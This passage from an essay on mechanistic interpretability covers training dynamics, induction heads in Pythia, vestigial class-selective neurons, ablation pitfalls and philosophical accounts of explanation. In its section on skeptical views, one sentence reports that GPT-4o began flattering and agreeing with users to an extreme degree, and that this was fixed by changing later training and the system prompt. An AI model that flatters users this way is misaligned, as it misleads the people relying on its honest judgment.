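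This account's strength is that it predicts the loss of a general ability from data on which performance never declines. But a good fit to the outputs does not show that the network contains four separate circuits. Park and colleagues offer what they call preliminary evidence about the mechanism. They could reconstruct the stored chains from the network's feed-forward neurons after retrieval had returned, but not while the network was inferring from pairs.

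### Where the explanations disagree

All three accounts agree that the temporary strategy appears early and that the later one has a lower loss on the training data. They lead to different expectations in other cases, though the papers do not spell out all of these:

| Experiment | Shared parts | Loss and complexity | Competing algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use data on which only the general strategy works | It forms more slowly | It lasts, and its speed does not depend on shared parts | It forms at least as easily, since it has no rival |
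| Make both strategies equally accurate | The one that forms first stays | The simpler one wins, even if it forms second | Nothing drives out an established strategy |
| Widen the network | Less competition for space, so both may last | Depends on how width changes the complexity of each | Depends on which algorithm gains more speed |

Only Singh and colleagues ran the experiment in the first row, and the result supports their account for their task. Their experiment with identical drawings made the two strategies closer to equal, but the outcome fits all three accounts. ICL formed first in that experiment, and the effect of penalizing large weights suggests that ICL may also be the simpler strategy. Separating the accounts would require a task where the more complex strategy forms first.

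Experiments have given conflicting results on the effect of width. Wider networks kept ICL for longer in the handwriting task. In the task with Markov chains, a network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before it inferred probabilities from pairs at all. Park and colleagues conclude that the wider network memorized faster. Extra width probably both prolongs ICL and speeds up memorization, and which effect dominates may depend on how much there is to memorize.

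Another explanation, which Carroll and colleagues attribute to a 2024 paper by Chan, Chen, György and Schuurmans, is that copying from the context is more accurate than memory while the network has seen few examples of a class, but less accurate later. If so, ICL should fade first for common classes, which one could check by testing common and rare classes separately.

### Language models trained on natural text

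Language models might keep ICL for longer because text contains many different words with very unequal frequencies, and both properties slowed the decline of ICL in the small experiments. But language models do move away from some early strategies. As described earlier, the Pythia models' predictions first came close to the frequencies of word pairs and then diverged from them.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that some attention heads in Pythia change roles during training. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much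 more probable the correct answer became.

In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the later function vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as they took on the new role. No head changed from a function vector head into an induction head. The models' accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt kept improving throughout. Individual heads therefore stopped acting as induction heads without the models losing the ability to use examples in the prompt, unlike in the small transformers.

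Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. Testing this would require removing induction heads during training and seeing whether function vector heads still form, which they leave to future work. They also consider that these heads may perform both computations, and that their induction scores may fall only because their attention has become more varied. They examined only eight checkpoints per model, so the changeover could be more or less gradual than it looks.

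Many induction heads remain in the finished models, and whether they seem useful depends on the measure. In models with more than a billion weights, ablating the induction heads that were not also top function vector heads reduced accuracy on the example-based tasks about as little as ablating random heads. Olsson and colleagues used a broader measure, which is how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones. On that measure, ablating these induction heads did more harm than ablating function vector heads in all but the smaller models. Someone who tested only the example-based tasks might wrongly conclude that these heads are left over from early training.

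### Neurons left over from early training

The best candidates for vestigial structures are neurons in image classifiers that respond mostly to one class, such as cats. Researchers measure this selectivity as

(m − r) / (m + r)

where m is the neuron's average activity for its favorite class and r is its average for all the others. A neuron with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the training loss that rewards or penalizes selectivity. Reducing selectivity raised the accuracy of a ResNet18 trained on small ImageNet pictures by over 2 percentage points. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, but removing nearly all of it lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every case. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that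 performance improves without selective neurons, but that describes only part of these results. Together, they support the weaker claim that a network can do about as well with far less selectivity.

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) examines why selective neurons form if networks don't need them. It follows these neurons through the training of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training data). Over the next few epochs, it fell in the early and middle layers but did not disappear, and it stayed high in the last group of layers.

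Ranadive and colleagues then penalized selectivity in the early and middle layers, starting at different times. A strong penalty lowered the final accuracy if it began at the start of training, but made little difference if it began at the end of the first epoch. They conclude that selective neurons are essential early in training and remain afterwards even though the network no longer needs them. They suspect that the network is nearly linear at first, so even its early layers can contribute directly to a crude classification. In support of this, early and late layers responded to images similarly during the first few epochs and much less similarly afterwards.

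There is good evidence that the finished network does not need much selectivity in these layers, but the evidence that early selectivity is essential is weaker. A mild penalty on selectivity from the beginning did no harm, and networks slowly recovered if the strong penalty ended after a few epochs. Strongly promoting selectivity at the start also did harm, so part of the damage may come from disturbing a network that has not yet settled. Applying an equally strong penalty to an unrelated property during the first epoch would control for this.

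The ablation results were less clear. In two of the three groups of early and middle layers, removing the most selective neurons did more damage early in training than later. But in all three groups, removing random neurons did more damage than removing selective ones at every stage. Only in the last group of layers were the selective neurons more important than random ones throughout training.

### Why removing a leftover part can still do damage

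In the Quanta interview, Saphra warns that shutting off a neuron may harm a model simply because the neuron interacts strongly with other parts. Two small examples show how this can happen even when the neuron contributes nothing useful.

Suppose a leftover neuron always outputs 5, and the next layer has learned a bias of −5 to compensate. Setting the neuron to zero shifts the next layer's input by 5 and may ruin the network's predictions, even though the neuron carried no information. To avoid this, one can replace the neuron's output with its average instead of zero, as Yin and Steinhardt did for attention heads.

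Now suppose the leftover neuron's output h varies with the input and adds 2h to the network's answer, while a newer neuron adds −2h, so the two cancel. Removing either one causes an error, and so does replacing its output with the average, because the other neuron's contribution still varies. Removing both causes no error. Gradient descent can leave such a pair in place indefinitely because the loss depends only on the sum of the two contributions. Weight decay would shrink both, but perhaps slowly.

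One way to deal with this problem is to remove the part and briefly train the rest of the network. If performance returns almost at once, the network probably needed only to readjust. It might also have built a replacement, so one should compare the recovery time with the recovery time after removing a part of equal size that is known to matter. Conversely, a part may matter even if removing it does no damage, because another component may be able to take over.

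### Telling the four cases apart

A circuit that formed during training can be in one of four states when training ends. It is active if performance depends on it, and suppressed if it still works but other components override it. It is vestigial if parts of it remain but the network does not need them, and absent if the network can no longer carry out the circuit's computation. A suppressed circuit may also be unnecessary, but it can become active again if further training or editing weakens the components that override it.

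Distinguishing these states requires at least one checkpoint from before the circuit formed, one from its peak, several from its decline and the final one. Continuing the run well past its planned end is worthwhile if possible, since the 2022 experiments stopped before ICL had peaked. At each checkpoint, the circuit and its behavior need separate measurements. The behavioral test needs to include inputs on which the possible strategies give different answers, because accuracy on the training task can stay at 100% while one strategy replaces another.

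The Flip test alone is not enough to tell whether ICL has survived training. A low score means that the network usually outputs the memorized labels, but ICL may still be present. The ICL test uses labels that the network has not associated with the images, so memorized labels do not interfere. A checkpoint that scores low on Flip but well above chance on the ICL test contains ICL in a suppressed form.

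Activation patching helps when no such test exists. Kendiukhov describes saving a component's activations on an input the model gets right, then inserting them while the model processes an input it gets wrong. If the answer becomes correct, those activations were enough to restore the behavior. Inserting activations from a failed run into a successful one tests whether the component is necessary.

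| State | What to expect | Test that decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Removing it does lasting damage | Block it from its peak onwards and see whether final performance suffers | Second-layer heads in the handwriting task |
| Suppressed | The behavior fails only when a rival strategy gives another answer | Disable the rival and see whether the behavior returns | ICL in the same network, partway through its decline |
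| Vestigial | The structure is measurable, and removing it does little or only temporary damage | Suppress it from its peak onwards and see whether final performance stays the same | Selective neurons in a ResNet-50's early and middle layers |
| Absent | The behavior fails even without a rival | Insert the missing part from the peak checkpoint and see whether the behavior returns | First-layer heads that attend to the preceding image, at the end of training |

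Any weights inserted from another checkpoint should come from the same training run. Each part of a circuit should also be assessed separately. In the handwriting task, the complete ICL circuit is gone by the end of training, but its second half remains and is essential to the strategy that replaced it.

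## Combining the training history with a circuit account

A circuit account and a learning-history explanation answer different questions, so both can be true of the same network. Researchers still disagree about how the two relate. Some doubt that a circuit account can be trusted without the history. Another question is what the history adds to a complete circuit account.

### How much the finished network can show

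In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, Naomi Saphra uses the title phrase to criticize methods that examine only a model's final state and ignore how it developed. She compares their results to the old European belief that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was being hospitable. The belief matched what people saw, and it lasted until someone asked how the cuckoo's behavior had evolved.

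An easily interpretable pattern in a trained network might be central to what the network does, vestigial, or a side effect of training that never had a use. Interventions on the trained network help tell these apart, but Saphra sees two limits. Researchers can often make only slight changes to particular units, which may miss how features interact. The changes also put the network in states that never occurred in training, where it may behave erratically whether or not the pattern matters.

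In an example from her own work, her coauthors had trained text classifiers from different random seeds and found that the finished models fell into clusters that generalized differently. They suspected that some runs had become trapped in a worse region of the loss surface. But the finished models alone could not rule out a simpler explanation, that the worse cluster was only an earlier stage that slower runs had not yet left. Checkpoints helped rule this out by showing that models near the center of either cluster became more closely tied to it as training continued, although some other models did move to the better cluster.

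Saphra asks researchers to repeat their analysis at several training checkpoints, which is a more modest proposal than her title suggests. She accepts that causal claims need interventions, and that some claims, such as the claim that a neuron responds to a certain property, need no training history.

Biderman and colleagues set a higher standard for an account of training. It should let people predict a model's properties, then change a run that is going wrong, and finally design training that produces the properties they want. They add that none of these abilities is enough alone, since someone can predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs without knowing what causes it.

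The first checkpoint, taken before training, provides strong evidence against judging an interpretation by how plausible it looks. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features of which only a few are active at a time, give plausible interpretations even of networks with random weights. So do saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that matter most to the output. An interpretation that looks equally good before training cannot be showing something the network learned. This is a serious problem for methods that only describe activity, but less so for a circuit that researchers have tested by ablation, because an untrained network cannot do the task.

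Defenders of circuit work rely on such tests. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend studying a trained network much as biologists study an organism. Researchers break a behavior into simpler functions, assign each function to a part, and manipulate the parts to check. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified it as a phone. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which explains the error and predicts similar ones. They didn't need training checkpoints to find this explanation, but they would need the training history to explain why CLIP acquired such neurons, or how to train a similar model without them.

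*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* predicts that circuit research and the theory of training will each supply what the other lacks. Circuit researchers find phenomena that theorists can try to derive. For example, researchers found Fourier features in networks trained on modular addition before Kunin and colleagues derived the order in which those features form. Theorists can test what circuit researchers usually assume, such as that a feature or circuit resides in particular components. In a two-layer linear network, for instance, training determines the geometry of the hidden layer but not what any single unit does, so it would be a mistake to look for meaning in single units there. The paper also acknowledges that a mathematical theory of training will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own.

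So far this exchange has produced more for small networks than for deployed ones. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) defends the field but describes a case in which it played no visible part. OpenAI's GPT-4o had begun to flatter and agree with its users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem in the model's behavior, found its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for the problem or derived it from a theory of training.

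### The objection from the final weights

The probabilities that a network assigns to its possible outputs depend only on its weights and its input. If one network reached its weights through a year of training and someone typed the same weights into another by hand, the two would assign the same probabilities for every input. Once we know the weights, therefore, we can learn nothing more about the network's present behavior from its training history.

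This is correct, so advocates of training history should accept that if a circuit account completely and accurately describes what the weights do, no discovery about how those weights arose can refute it.

But nobody has such an account of a large model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it the strange paradox of the field that researchers know every weight and can compute the output for any input, yet do not understand the system. Until they do, the training history can serve as evidence about the present mechanism. In the small transformer that switched from in-context to in-weights learning, checkpoints showed that the second layer hardly changed during the switch. The layer was therefore probably still matching and copying, which suggested what the changed first layer must be supplying to it. This hypothesis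 still has to be tested in the finished network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard is that an explanation's intermediate steps should match the model's activations layer by layer, which makes no reference to training. Used this way, the history is a source of hypotheses, and we would no longer need it for that purpose if we could easily understand a network from its weights.

Other questions would remain even then, because they are about other possible training runs rather than this network's present behavior. We cannot tell from one set of weights whether a different seed would have produced the same circuit, or what would have happened with different data. The experiments in which removing repetitive text delayed induction heads answered a question of this kind by training new models.

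Further training is a harder case. Suppose two networks have one weight in each layer, with a = b = 1 in the first and a = 10 and b = 0.1 in the second. Both multiply their input by 1, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. If both are then trained to multiply by 2, the equations for a single mode imply that the first takes about 0.74τ to cover 90% of the distance from 1 to 2, while the second takes about 0.023τ, roughly a thirtieth of the time.

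Anyone who knows the two weights and has a theory of how training changes them can calculate both times without knowing where the weights came from. With an optimizer such as Adam, they also need its running averages. Training history only determined which of many equally accurate settings the network reached, and knowing it is useful mainly to someone who has not examined the weights. For example, someone who learns that training started from tiny weights can infer that the layers are nearly balanced.

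The objection therefore shows that a record of one training run adds nothing to a complete account of the network's present behavior. It doesn't apply to the theory of training, because that theory also covers networks nobody has trained yet.

### Choosing the level of the history

A history needs a subject that lasts long enough to have one. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* shows that the choice of subject is not obvious. Its main example is a task in which the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should prefer "Mary" to "John". In the Pythia models, the circuit for this has three steps:

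1. Induction heads, together with heads that detect repeated tokens in most of the models, register that "John" has occurred twice.
2. Other heads pass on which name that was and where it stood.
3. Name-mover heads use this information to attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Copy suppression heads meanwhile lower the probability of the repeated name.

In the Pythia model with 160 million weights, one head in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Similarly, the main successor head, which continues series such as the days of the week, stopped doing so near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 started. The model's performance did not fall in either case.

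The three steps were much more stable. To measure a step's importance, the researchers disabled the heads responsible for it and divided the resulting damage by the damage from disabling everything that could feed into the next step. This share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name-mover and copy suppression heads. Once the circuit had formed, the share stayed stable across checkpoints in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights.

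The history of a particular head therefore differs from the history of the algorithm, which applies to more models. Biderman and colleagues conclude that a statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is at the wrong level for a theory. There is also a mathematical reason to expect this, because exchanging two heads in the same layer, along with all their weights, does not change the network's outputs, and random initialization draws both heads' weights from the same distribution. Which head becomes the name-mover then depends on the random starting weights and the order of the data, so we cannot predict it from the architecture and the data distribution alone.

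No level of description is right for every purpose, though. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that biologists study mechanisms within mechanisms, from ecosystems down to molecules, and that none of these levels is the only mechanistic one. Someone who plans to edit a particular head in a particular checkpoint needs to know that heads can change roles, while someone who wants to know what the next model will learn needs the history of the algorithm. A sensible rule is to use the most detailed description that stays the same across all the runs the question is about. A vaguer description, such as "the model learns to complete names", would also stay the same across runs, but it would leave out the mechanism.

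The evidence for stable algorithms is still narrow. The researchers tracked the algorithm over time for only this task, which even small models can learn, and they warn that harder tasks may be solvable by several algorithms. All the Pythia models also share an architecture and training data, so agreement between them is weak evidence about other families. The researchers suggest that models learn tasks in order of how often they are useful. All the Pythia models saw the same mixture of tasks, which might explain why models of different sizes acquired these abilities at similar token counts.

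### Causes and mathematical constraints

The derivations of learning order consist of equations, so one can ask whether they identify causes. On the philosopher James Woodward's account, one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. By this test, singular values are causes of the learning order. In the example with modes of strength 4, 2 and 1, suppose we change the desired outputs for the first two inputs from (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0) to (4.5, −0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 4.5, 0). This raises the strength of the second mode from 2 to 5 without changing the other two. From u₀ = 0.001, the network now learns the altered mode first, at 0.85τ, and the mode of strength 4 second, at 1.04τ.

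The initial weights and the second layer are also causes of the order by the same test, because changing either can remove it. The explanation is still causal even though we find the order by solving an equation. The equation describes how the weights at one moment produce the change at the next, and solving it means following that process over time.

Other parts of the theory look different. Marc Lange has argued that some explanations are distinctively mathematical, because they show that a fact was more inevitable than any causal powers could make it. In his best-known example, a mother fails to divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children because 23 is not divisible by three.

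A linear network with two hidden units offers a close parallel, because the explanation of what it learns contains both a constraint and a cause. From the example data, it learns only the modes of strength 4 and 2. The constraint is that its rank cannot exceed two, whatever the data, optimizer or starting point. The cause is that the missing mode, of strength 1, was the weakest in this data, and different data could have made another mode the weakest.

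Invariant manifolds are harder to classify. For example, two hidden neurons with identical weights stay identical under gradient descent. This looks like a constraint in Lange's sense because it follows from a symmetry: exchanging the neurons changes nothing. However, it holds only because gradient descent updates both neurons in the same way. Dropout, which randomly disables neurons during training, would separate them, so the choice of training procedure is a cause by Woodward's test. The symmetry is enough to explain the result if the question takes gradient descent for granted, but the procedure is part of the answer if the question is why this network's neurons never separated.

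Ordinary networks start with random weights, so they are near such manifolds at best. Their training is better compared to explanations from instability. *Mathematical Explanation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of the Kirkwood gaps, regions of the asteroid belt that are nearly empty because an asteroid that starts there is overwhelmingly likely to leave. Similarly, training rarely ends at a saddle because saddles are unstable. How long the network stays near a saddle needs a separate explanation, because it depends on causes such as the size of the initial weights and the strength of the next mode.

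According to *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wesley Salmon separated etiological aspects of explanation, which trace an event's causal history, from constitutive ones, which describe the internal mechanisms that make it what it is. This distinction matches the two kinds of explanation here quite closely. Carl Craver later proposed a test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Changing the part should change the behavior of the whole, and changing what the whole is doing should change the part.

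An induction head meets both conditions. Ablating it impairs copying, and giving the model text without repetitions changes the head's activity. Baumgartner and Casini report in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that the test met decisive criticism as a theory and that Craver and colleagues replaced it in 2021. The test is still a fair summary of what circuit researchers try to show, and it does not refer to the past.

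Training history and circuit accounts are connected at every training step, because the gradient depends on what the network is computing at that moment. In Reddy's model of the induction circuit, the gradient for matching is proportional to the strength of the output step, so explaining why matching begins to grow requires explaining what the output step already does. A derived history is in this sense a series of small circuit accounts, with a rule for how each one changes into the next.

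### A template for one circuit

A joint explanation should state separately what the circuit does, what made it form, and what became of it. It should also say what kind of evidence supports each claim and in which networks researchers obtained it. The table does this for the induction circuit:

| Part of the explanation | Claim | Evidence | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | One head marks each token with the one before it, and a later head finds the match and copies what followed | Attention measurements and ablation | Finished language models |
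| Level | Induction heads keep their place in the name-completing algorithm while individual heads change | Disabling each step at many checkpoints | Pythia, 160 million to 2.8 billion weights |
| Constraint | One ordinary attention layer is not enough | Argument from the architecture, and one-layer models that never form the circuit | Any ordinary one-layer transformer |
| Order of formation | Output first, then matching, then attention to the previous token | Derivation | A simplified model with three trainable numbers |
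| Cause of the plateau | Each part learns slowly while others are missing | Supplying ideal parts from the start | A two-layer transformer on labeled images |
| Cause of the timing | Repetitive text makes the circuit form sooner | Retraining with examples removed or repeated | Pythia, 14 to 160 million weights |
| Effect when formed | Later tokens become easier to predict | Ablation during training | Transformers with up to six layers |
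| Fate | Many heads remain, and some take on another role | Scores at eight checkpoints, and ablation at the end | Several Pythia models |

No single network provides evidence for every row of the table. Reading the table as one explanation therefore assumes that the induction circuit is the same in a classifier of handwritten characters and in a language model. That is plausible for the circuit's mechanism but less certain for its training history.

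The weakest row is the order of formation. In the derivation, attention to the previous token forms last, but in the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues followed, heads that attend to the previous token formed before the induction heads. This may be because such heads are useful in natural text even without an induction circuit, since the last two words predict the next one better than the last word alone. They have no such use in the simplified task. If this is the reason, the derived order should appear when a transformer trains on random tokens in which only repeated sequences are predictable. If it doesn't, the derived order probably depends on one of the other simplifications, such as starting from weights of exactly zero.

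Pythia's public checkpoints are too far apart to show the order in which copying, matching and attention to the previous token develop. Its induction heads emerge soon after 2 billion tokens, or around step 1,000, and the neighboring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000. Someone would have to retrain a small model with several seeds, save it every few steps in that interval, and measure the three components separately. A different order would refute the table's history for that model but would not change the mechanism row.

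The same table for the circuit that completes "Mary" would have good entries for mechanism and level, and approximate dates for when each type of head appears. The rows for a derived order and for the causes of the timing would be empty. The researchers infer from timing that the name-mover heads brought about the ability, since these heads appear during or just before its rise. To fill the causal row, one could penalize name-moving attention during training, with an equally strong penalty on unrelated attention as a control, and see whether the ability appears late or develops by another route.
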